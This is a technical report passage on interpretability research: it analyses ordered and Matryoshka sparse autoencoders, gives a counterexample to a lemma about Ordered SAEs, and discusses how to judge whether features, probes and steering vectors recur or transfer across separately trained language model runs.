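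### Why training may not reach the ordered solution

Unequal penalties are another way to order the coordinates of a linear autoencoder. The equal L2 penalty that Kunin and colleagues analysed leaves the code free to rotate. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* instead gives the first coordinate the smallest penalty and each later one a larger penalty, so the loss is lowest when the first coordinate encodes the direction with the most variance. If the variances are distinct and the penalties small enough, every local minimum gives the principal components in order, up to sign.

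Both methods are slow. Training quickly finds the right subspace, then turns the axes very gradually, because the loss barely changes as they rotate. The condition number is the ratio of the steepest curvature at the solution to the gentlest, and gradient descent slows down as it rises. For nested dropout with *k* coordinates, the condition number is more than 8(*k* − 1)², even with the best choice of probabilities. This lower bound is 8 for two coordinates, about 2,900 for 20 and about 78,000 for 100.

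In a test on synthetic data with 1,000 variables, neither method came reasonably close to the principal axes within 50,000 passes through the data when the code was large. Switching to Adam did not solve the problem. The reconstruction error fell early, so it was of almost no use for detecting that the axes were still wrong. Two runs stopped at this stage could both reconstruct the data well and still have different axes, even though the objective determines the axes.

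An update rule that rotates the code directly was much faster, which shows that gradient-based training can find the axes. Near the solution, its rate of convergence equals the smallest eigenvalue gap, so it also converges slowly when that gap is small.

Another problem with nested dropout is that later coordinates get little training. Rippel and colleagues trained a network with 100 image features in which each longer prefix was 10% less likely to be sampled than the one before. Only about 0.5% of sampled prefixes went past the 50th feature. Their remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each coordinate once it has settled and continues training the rest.

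Imposing an order can also work in autoencoders with an activation function. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Refinetti and Goldt (2022) computed each neuron's error using only that neuron and the ones before it. On synthetic data whose principal components were sine waves, this recovered the waves, while ordinary training reached the same error but found mixtures of them. However, the networks reached that error by shrinking their encoder weights until the activation function was almost linear, so the result is weak evidence about networks that depend on their nonlinearity.

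### From nested prefixes to ordered dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are sparse dictionaries trained so that each of several prefixes can reconstruct the activations on its own. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed the activations five times, using the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them. Training minimised the sum of the five errors.

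Nesting was meant to preserve general features. In a large SAE, a latent for female words may stop responding to "Lily" once another latent covers that name, a problem called absorption. A short prefix excludes any "Lily" latent that comes later, so the general latent has to keep responding to the name. In a test using words' first letters, with about 40 active latents per token, absorption was 0.05 with nesting and 0.49 in a comparable SAE without it. Nesting lowered explained variance slightly, from 72% to 70%.

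Five prefixes give only a coarse order. The first 2,048 latents can still be in any order among themselves, as can the latents within each later block. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new prefix lengths for each batch, which could in principle give every latent its own position in the order over time. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that neither version is guaranteed to find the same features on every run.

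*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) goes further with Ordered SAEs, in which a prefix ends at every latent. For each input, the SAE keeps its *m* largest activations and then drops any that come after a chosen position. The loss is a weighted average of the errors over all positions, as in nested dropout.

They scored stability and order separately, so their experiments test Sankaran's explanation fairly directly. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity of matched decoder vectors, as Song and colleagues did. They measured orderedness as the rank correlation between the positions of matched latents, which is 1 if two dictionaries list them in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

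### Tests with known features

Wang and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active in each of 100,000 samples. Some directions were much more common than others, which gave them a true order. The researchers trained each kind of SAE from ten seeds:

| SAE | Agreement between seeds | Agreement with true directions | Orderedness against the truth | Reconstruction error |
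|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.054 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.0073 |

Ordering increased agreement with the true directions much more than agreement between seeds. The plain SAEs agreed with each other more than with the true directions, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. If two dictionaries err in unrelated ways, the cosine between them should be roughly the product of their cosines with the true directions. For the Ordered SAEs this gives 0.814², or 0.66, almost exactly the measured agreement between seeds. For the plain SAEs it gives 0.23, far below the measured 0.572. The calculation is rough because the scores average over latents of varying quality, but it shows why agreement between seeds is poor evidence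 of accuracy.

The reconstruction errors complicate the comparison. An order is an extra restriction, so an ordered SAE cannot have a lower error than the best possible plain SAE of the same size. Yet the plain SAEs' error was more than three times as high, so they had evidently stopped at poor solutions. The ordered training may have helped mainly by making good solutions easier to find. It also used unit sweeping and gradually reduced the number of active latents, both of which can affect which solution training reaches.

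Wang and colleagues also found the low error surprising, and ran a second test based on Song and colleagues' synthetic data, with 32 directions in 16 dimensions and three active at a time. The Ordered SAEs had a higher reconstruction error than the plain ones, as one would expect because imposing an order restricts them. They were no more stable than the best alternatives. When all directions were about equally common, Ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all scored around 0.9 against the true directions. The Ordered SAEs did order their features better, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the true order.

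### Tests on language models

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B from nine seeds and compared Ordered SAEs with both kinds of Matryoshka SAE. They compared versions with similar errors because the Ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly less well.

Orderedness between seeds reached almost 0.8 for the Ordered SAEs. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes, it was about 0.5 over longer stretches of latents but close to 0 within the first 128, which formed a single block. The argument about missing prefixes predicts this near-zero value, because the loss doesn't distinguish positions within a block.

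The early latents of the Ordered SAEs matched better across seeds than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but the Ordered SAEs were less stable over the whole dictionary. Their running average stability, taken from the start of the dictionary, fell below that of the random-prefix version somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Because this is a running average, individual latents must have become less stable than their counterparts earlier.

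The pattern was similar on Pythia-70M, but the crossover came much sooner, at about 128 latents. On this model, Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes were more stable than the Ordered SAEs, though less consistently ordered. When the two SAEs were trained on different text collections, one on the Pile and the other on Dolma, orderedness and stability were about 0.1 to 0.2 lower.

A further comparison suggests why later latents do badly. When two Ordered SAEs started from the same seed but trained on different text, their orderedness was nearly 1 and their stability was 0.8 across the whole dictionary. But the order of the latents had barely changed since the start of training, and Wang and colleagues suspect that later latents received few updates. If so, the two SAEs agreed largely because they had kept the same starting weights. With different seeds, the later latents would start out different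 and, with so little training, stay different.

Unit sweeping might help, but the researchers did not use it on language models. Their main comparisons on those models also left out a plain SAE, so the results show how a strict order compares with a coarse one but not whether either is better than no order.

### A gap in the theorem about Ordered SAEs

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem for data that are exact sparse sums of unit-length directions, where the directions meet the spark condition and no activations are negative. According to the theorem, any best solution of the ordered loss consists of the true directions, ordered from most to least often active.

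The argument depends on a lemma that any best solution of the ordered loss also minimises the error of the full dictionary. Rippel and colleagues proved a similar result for linear autoencoders, but their proof could use the fact that the principal components minimise the error of every prefix at once. A sparse dictionary may have no solution that does this.

The lemma's proof is by contradiction. Suppose a best solution leaves an error vector *r*ᵢ on each sample *i*, not all of them zero, and let *y*ᵢ be the last latent's activation on that sample. The proof forms the vector

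*v* = *y*₁*r*₁ + *y*₂*r*₂ + … + *y*ₙ*r*ₙ

and tilts the last decoder vector slightly towards *v*. This would reduce the full dictionary's error without affecting any shorter prefix, so the solution could not have been the best.

However, the proof infers that *v* is nonzero from the fact that some errors and some activations are nonzero. This does not follow, because the terms in *v* can cancel. For example, if the last latent has an activation of 1 on two samples, with errors of (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), then *v* is zero. At a best solution, *v* cannot have a component perpendicular to the last decoder vector, since tilting the vector towards that component would reduce the error. The argument therefore shows that the last decoder vector is well placed, but it does not show that the dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly.

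The proof has a separate case for a last latent that is never active. The argument there is that removing the latent would lower the loss, but the latent does nothing, so removing it leaves the loss unchanged.

Even if the lemma were true, the theorem's order could be wrong, because it ranks directions by how often they are active, while the loss depends on how much error each one removes. Suppose two perpendicular directions are never active together. One has an activation of 1 on 60% of samples, and the other has an activation of 2 on the remaining 40%. Putting the common direction first leaves a first-prefix error of 0.4 × 2² = 1.6, while putting the rarer one first leaves 0.6 × 1² = 0.6, so the best solution reverses the theorem's order.

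### An example in which order blends two features

The lemma itself fails in a simple example constructed for this report. Two true directions, A and B, have length 1 and are 30 degrees apart. Each sample is one of these directions with an activation of 1, A in 60% of samples and B in 40%. The SAE has two latents and can use at most one per sample. Its two prefixes each have a weight of one half.

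The true dictionary, ordered A then B, can reconstruct every sample when both latents are available. But if the SAE uses the second latent for B's samples, the first prefix misses them completely. Its error is 0.4, so the loss is 0.20. If the SAE uses the first latent for B's samples instead, the squared error on each is sin² 30° = 0.25 in both prefixes. This lowers the loss to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, the lowest the true dictionary can achieve.

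If the first latent points halfway between A and B and every sample uses it, each sample is 15 degrees away, so the loss is sin² 15° = 0.067. This is lower than the true dictionary's loss. A direction 11.7 degrees from A is slightly better, because A is more common.

| First latent | Use of latents | First-prefix error | Full error | Loss with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Loss with weights 0.05 and 0.95 |
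|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One for A, the other for B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A | First latent for all samples | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Halfway between A and B | First latent for all samples | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 11.7 degrees from A | First latent for all samples | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

With equal weights, the last row is the best solution. Its full dictionary leaves an error, although the true dictionary would leave none, which contradicts the lemma. The example meets the theorem's conditions, including the spark condition, which holds because A and B are not parallel.

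The direction in that row is the first principal component of the uncentered data, because using one latent for every sample reduces the problem to finding the best single direction. This direction is unique, so every run that reaches the best solution learns the same first latent, even though no sample points that way. The second latent is never active, so its direction doesn't affect the loss and can differ from run to run.

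A plain SAE with the same two latents does better in this example, because its only perfect solution is A and B, in either order. Adding an order here replaces those two identifiable features with one repeatable blend and one arbitrary direction.

The first latent would still blend A and B if the activations were fitted separately for each prefix. The true dictionary would then have a loss of 0.05, but moving the first latent about 7 degrees from A towards B would reduce the loss to 0.039.

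### When order preserves the true features

Real SAEs show a related kind of blending. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than the data has features. One case had a single latent and two perpendicular features, where the second was active only when the first was. The first feature was active alone on 30% of samples and with the second on 10%. The loss had one minimum, where the latent was a mixture of the two features. Without a sparsity penalty, the best latent works out to be about 17 degrees from the first feature. A stronger penalty did not move the minimum.

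They call this hedging. The short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they are especially prone to it. In ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far more common with 4,096 latents or fewer but still occurred at 65,536. The first prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' large SAE had only 2,048 latents. Nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting the prefix weights could improve the balance but did not eliminate either problem.

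An ordered loss is guaranteed to keep the true features only if the best dictionary of each size contains the best smaller ones. Principal components always have this property. Sparse features have it in some cases, such as when they are perpendicular, never active together and unequal in total strength. They can lose it when they overlap in direction or tend to occur together. Matryoshka training can still keep related features separate. In Bussmann and colleagues' synthetic test with a hierarchy of features, it recovered nearly all the true directions, while a plain SAE mixed parent features with their children.

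Giving short prefixes less weight can protect the true features. In the example with A and B, a first-prefix weight of 0.05 reduces the true dictionary's loss to 0.02, well below the halfway direction's 0.067. The true dictionary remains the best solution as long as that weight is below about 0.16. But a small weight also enforces the order less strongly. At 0.05, listing B before A gives a loss of 0.03 instead of 0.02, a difference so small that training may be slow to correct a wrong order.

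## What a comparison of features between runs can show

Whether a feature counts as having recurred depends on which differences the comparison ignores. Common methods range from strict to loose.

### Strict and loose comparisons

| Comparison | Differences it ignores | Suitable method | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same index | None, or only scale | Correlate feature 10 with feature 10 | Features kept their content and their place | Whether runs with separate starts would agree |
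| Permutation | Order | One-to-one matching | Individual features recur | Whether they match real causes in the data |
| Rotation | Order, signs and choice of perpendicular axes | Procrustes alignment or CKA | The runs arrange the inputs in a similar shape | Whether any single feature recurs |
| Any invertible linear map | All of these, plus stretching and skewing | CCA, or linear regression tested on new inputs | A weighted sum can recover the same information from either run | Whether distances and the relative strength of features agree |

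A reordering is one kind of rotation, and a rotation is one kind of linear map, so each row of the table allows every map that the rows above it allow. The best fit therefore never gets worse further down the table. In Nelson and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs, the best linear map left less than half the error of the best reordering. Reporting only the linear map's error would hide how poorly the neurons matched. Looser maps also fit unrelated data better, so each score needs its own chance baseline.

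A small change can make the same-index test fail even when the features have a meaningful order. If a second dictionary had one extra latent at the front, every later latent would shift by one place and the test would fail at every index. But the rank correlation that Wang and colleagues use to measure orderedness would stay close to 1.

### When runs share a starting point

A shared starting point can raise the score in any row of the table, even if the data do not determine the features. Suppose two SAEs start with the same decoder vector *s* for latent 10, and training turns the two copies in unrelated directions until each has a cosine of *c* with *s*. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the unrelated parts are nearly at right angles to each other, so the two final vectors have a cosine of about *c*², or 0.81 if *c* is 0.9. Two SAEs that have learned nothing in common can therefore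 pass the usual threshold of 0.7 whenever *c* is above 0.84.

Decoder vectors can stay close to where they began. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) noticed that their SAEs' loss levelled off early, while the decoder vectors were still near their starting values. They then trained SAEs whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs explained at most about 6% less variance than ordinary ones, and their latents were about as easy to describe.

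The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its large and widely used public collection trained on the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with positive results, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed. Neighbouring layers might well share features anyway, but we can't tell from these SAEs how much of the agreement comes from the network rather than the seed.

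The Ordered SAEs described earlier suggest how large the effect can be. Two of them, trained on different text from the same seed, reached a stability of 0.8, the figure the *c*² rule gives if a typical latent keeps a cosine of 0.89 with its starting vector. Wang and colleagues found that a shared seed also helped Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes, but less, and that training changed the order of their latents much more. The size of the effect therefore depends on how far training moves the features, so an analyst cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

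One way to detect a shared initialization is to compare each final vector with its initial value. Another is to count the matched pairs whose two features have the same index. As with neurons, two independent dictionaries should have about one such pair, unless the objective imposes an order. Hundreds would be strong evidence that the runs were not independent.

#### Fine-tuned copies and later checkpoints

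A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the original, so comparing neurons with the same index can show what fine-tuning changed. If neuron 10's activations in the two models have a correlation of only 0.3, while most other neurons stay above 0.95, fine-tuning has probably changed what neuron 10 responds to.

SAEs can also transfer between a base language model and its fine-tuned chat version with only a little further training, according to work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) that McCann cites.

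Long training can weaken the correspondence. McCann compared one run of Pythia-70M at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.91 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. Rotating the activations raised the score on the other checkpoint from −0.86 to 0.73.

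McCann measures the size of a rotation *R* by its distance from the identity, ‖*R* − *I*‖. Here it was 16.81, about half the distance between separate runs, but the axes corresponded better than that comparison suggests. For any rotation in *d* dimensions,

‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the average cosine between each old axis and the new axis with the same index. With *d* = 512, a distance of 16.81 gives *m* = 0.72. For separate runs the average distance was 31.99, which gives *m* = 0.0006. So coordinate 10 late in training still largely corresponded to coordinate 10 near the start, whereas coordinate 10 in a separate run had no special connection with it. The checkpoint result comes from a single layer of a single run.

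### McCann's transfer test across nine runs

For the main experiment in a single-author preprint from May 2026, McCann used nine runs of Pythia-70M with different seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one run and applied it to another run's activations, first unchanged and then after a Procrustes rotation. Without the rotation, the average explained variance at seven places in the residual stream ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the middle of the network onward. With the rotation, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

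The result was similar in a much smaller transformer that checks sequences of brackets. Across five such models with entirely separate starts, explained variance was between −1.53 and −0.58 before the rotation and at least 0.965 after it.

This is good evidence that a run's SAE needs alignment before it can work on another run, but weaker evidence that the runs share individual features. On the bracket models, McCann also fed the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE explained 94 to 98% of the noise's variance. That noise contains no information about any particular input. A rotation that only gives the second run's activations roughly the right mean and covariance might therefore produce high explained variance.

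A more direct test is whether the same latent is active on the same tokens in both runs. For Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. Even with the rotation, many latents still behave differently in the two runs. By comparison, the stable latents that Lim and colleagues found in SAEs trained on a single network had a typical correlation of 0.90.

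#### Whether the rotation is random

McCann argues that the rotations between runs are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones, partly because their distance from the identity almost exactly matches the random prediction, √(2 × 512) = 32. A reordering that moves every coordinate is also exactly 32 from the identity, so this distance can't distinguish such a reordering from a random rotation.

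McCann also compared the rotations' eigenvalues with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference. This result doesn't rule out a reordering either. A reordering that moves every coordinate along one place and the last to the front has eigenvalues evenly spaced around a circle, and those of a large random rotation are spread almost as evenly.

A separate check provides the useful evidence. The nearest reordering was only about 7% closer to the fitted rotation than the identity was, which rules out a simple reordering. The check would probably not detect the slight preference for certain axes that de Varda and colleagues measured.

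#### Why the decoder vectors match too well

McCann also trained an SAE on each run and matched the decoder vectors across runs without any rotation. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders agree across runs while the encoders depend on each run's axes.

It is hard to see how this could be true if the axes differ by a random rotation. Decoder vectors are directions in the same space as the activations they rebuild, so if the second run's activations are rotated, its decoder vectors should be rotated too. They should then look like random directions when compared with the first run's dictionary.

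In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. McCann's dictionaries have 4,096 and 16,384 features, 8 and 32 times the width of the stream. The best match among that many random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16 for the smaller dictionary and 0.18 for the larger. A cosine of 0.9 is 20 standard deviations from zero.

A shared SAE seed would explain the puzzle, but McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised. If they all started with the same random decoder and training barely changed it, the decoder vectors would match across runs regardless of what the networks had learned. Each encoder would still have adapted to its own run, so it would fail on the others. Korznikov and colleagues showed with restricted SAEs that a nearly random decoder can reconstruct activations well.

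Short training makes this more plausible. McCann's Pythia activations came from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, while Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens. By the *c*² rule, an average match of 0.92 would require a typical decoder vector to keep a cosine of about 0.96 with its initial direction.

The explanation is unconfirmed, and it doesn't obviously fit the last layer, where only 62% of latents had a match above 0.5. The decoders there would have to have moved further from their shared start. Retraining the SAEs from separate seeds would settle the question. Applying the fitted rotation to the decoder vectors before matching them would also test it and take less compute. The matches should remain strong or improve if the runs share features up to a rotation, but fall to roughly the chance level if the matches come from a shared start.

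The recovery after rotation does not depend on the answer, because that test applies a single SAE to two sets of activations.

#### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output. McCann built three from the first Pythia run, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. Each was the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of 20 sentences. When McCann added them to the other runs without rotating them, the output probabilities changed 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run, measured by KL divergence.

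McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, which is misleading. KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether a vector for positive sentiment made the text more negative. A random rotation would also be expected to leave a vector nearly at right angles to its counterpart rather than reverse it. The larger effect may only mean that the unfamiliar direction disrupted the model.

In one set of bracket models, a vector for nesting depth transferred from one to another without rotation, but they all shared frozen input and output weights, which fixed the relevant direction in advance.

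McCann's abstract includes steering vectors among the things a rotation transfers. But in *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), a blog post about the same work, McCann lists as predictions that rotating steering vectors will improve their transfer, alongside a test on much larger models. McCann would consider the account false if rotation failed to improve SAE transfer between two such models.

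#### The nearest independent evidence

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment on these nine runs. Murphy and Brostow ran the closest independent test, but they compared different language models rather than repeated runs of one. They fitted a rotation on the steering directions for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words, across 56 pairs of models from different families.

For each test word, they added the rotated direction to the second model and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. In the middle layers, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the changes produced by the second model's own direction for that word. The best linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted to shuffled words gave no positive correlation. So a rotation can transfer steering vectors between models, even ones with different designs and training data.

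The agreement was far from exact. The late layers scored 0.77 on a similarity measure based on Procrustes alignment, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words.

Murphy and Brostow suggest a partial explanation for why rotations do almost as well as other linear maps. The layers of these models normalise the residual stream, dividing it by its length, before using it. Rotations preserve length, but stretching an axis changes the length of some vectors more than others. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 4), with length 5, into (6, 4), with length about 7.2, but leaves (0, 5) unchanged. The next layer's weights therefore cannot undo the effect on length for every input.

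This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't force two models to have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the angles agree because the models learn similar relations between concepts from the same world. They have not yet tested this.

### How few repeats can mislead

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in one run, trains five more and finds it in four of them. The obvious estimate of its reappearance rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.99. The lower limit is the rate *p* at which four or more successes in five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

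5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025

This gives *p* = 0.28. The upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer successes would be equally rare.

| Repeats that contain the feature | 95% interval for its reappearance rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

The run in which the researcher first found the feature does not count as a repeat, because the feature was certain to be there.

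In a large dictionary, many latents can reappear in every repeat by chance. If all 16,384 latents each had a 50% chance of reappearing in a given repeat, about 512 would still appear in all five. A list of latents "found every time" would then consist entirely of latents that return half the time. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing each latent with 95 other SAEs. A latent must reappear in 59 consecutive comparisons to establish, with 95% confidence, that its reappearance rate is at least 95%.

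Comparing two runs can give a useful estimate of the share of latents that match, because that share is an average over thousands of latents. The comparison shows much less about any particular latent.

Counting pairs can also make a study look larger than it is. Nine runs form 36 pairs, but each run belongs to eight of them, so one unusual run can affect eight results. McCann reports 56 rotations, one for each of eight other runs at seven places in the network, all relative to the first run. A peculiarity of the first run could therefore affect all 56.

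### Why a feature list is not an inventory

The latents of one SAE are only a sample of what that method can find in a network, since Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents that were not shared between runs. A safety researcher who searched one SAE for a latent related to deception and found none would have little reason to conclude that the network doesn't represent deception.

Combining many runs helps, but all of them may miss the same features. Korznikov and colleagues created data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some far rarer than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Two such SAEs could therefore match closely on the common directions and both lack most of the rare ones.

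A missing match is similarly weak evidence that the second run lacks a feature. The second run may spread the feature over several neurons, as Li and colleagues found in image networks. The SAE trained on that run may have missed the feature, or the test inputs may never have activated it. The best match may have scored just below the threshold.

The number of recurring latents can also depend on which run the search starts from. If run A has four near-copies of a latent and run B has one, nearest-neighbour matching counts four recurring latents when it starts from A and one when it starts from B.

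A researcher can look for the feature in the second network itself by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain the information, even if no single latent represents it. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

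### Moving probes and steering vectors

A probe from one run generally won't work on another until someone refits or aligns it. In the earlier 45-degree example, a probe for *f*₁ has weights (1, 0) in the first run but needs (0.71, −0.71) in the second.

Refitting a probe requires new labelled examples, and refitting a steering vector requires new contrasting sentences. Alignment requires only the activations of both models on the same inputs, so it may take less work when someone has many probes to move. Each probe still needs testing in its new model, because the alignment can fit well on average but poorly in the direction that the probe uses.

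The same formula converts both probes and steering vectors from one run to another only if the two runs' activations are related by a rotation. Suppose instead that the second run's activations are the first run's multiplied by 2. A probe then needs half the original weights to give the same score, while a steering vector needs to be twice as long to have the same effect. More generally, if each activation *x* in the first run equals *yA* in the second, the probe weights *w* become *Aw* and the steering vector *v* becomes *vA*⁻¹.

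### Whether a feature can be real in only one run

Some researchers would object that focusing on whether features recur between runs misses the purpose of studying a network. Someone who wants to know why a particular deployed model refused a request needs that model's features, and it hardly matters whether a retrained version would have them.

The two XOR networks described earlier support this view. If a researcher sets network A's first neuron to zero, A wrongly outputs 0 for the input (1, 0). The neuron therefore plays a causal role in A, and an explanation of A that left it out would be wrong, even though network B has no such neuron.

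In a similar test, Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained ten SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of a ten-class image classifier, and each learned a different set of latents. For each SAE, he chose the latent most strongly associated with churches and used its decoder vector to weaken the matching weights in the classifier's final layer. As he increased the strength of the edit, the classifier's accuracy on churches fell along almost the same curve for all ten SAEs. In the standard test, the other classes were largely unaffected.

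So an edit can have a reliable effect even when the dictionary used to make it is not reproducible. This is a fairly easy case, because the SAEs took their input from the last layer before the classification, where a single latent often dominated each class. Some of the difference between the ten dictionaries may also be only in the order of their latents, in which case the church latents could have been nearly the same each time.

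A successful edit also does not prove that the SAE has found a unit that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues restricted parts of their SAEs to random or nearly random values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. On a test of how well individual latents identify concepts, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. The restricted latents had real effects on the model, but learning their directions or activation patterns had added little to the scores.

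How easily a feature can be interpreted is no safer a guide, as Gerasimov and colleagues' control with an untrained GPT-2 suggested. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues reported similar results for Pythia models of many sizes, using several ways of randomising their weights.

A feature that appears in only one run can still be worth studying, but the evidence for it has to come from that run. A researcher should show that changing the feature alters the output as predicted, on inputs that weren't used to choose the feature, and that the effect of making the same change to a random direction matches the prediction less well.
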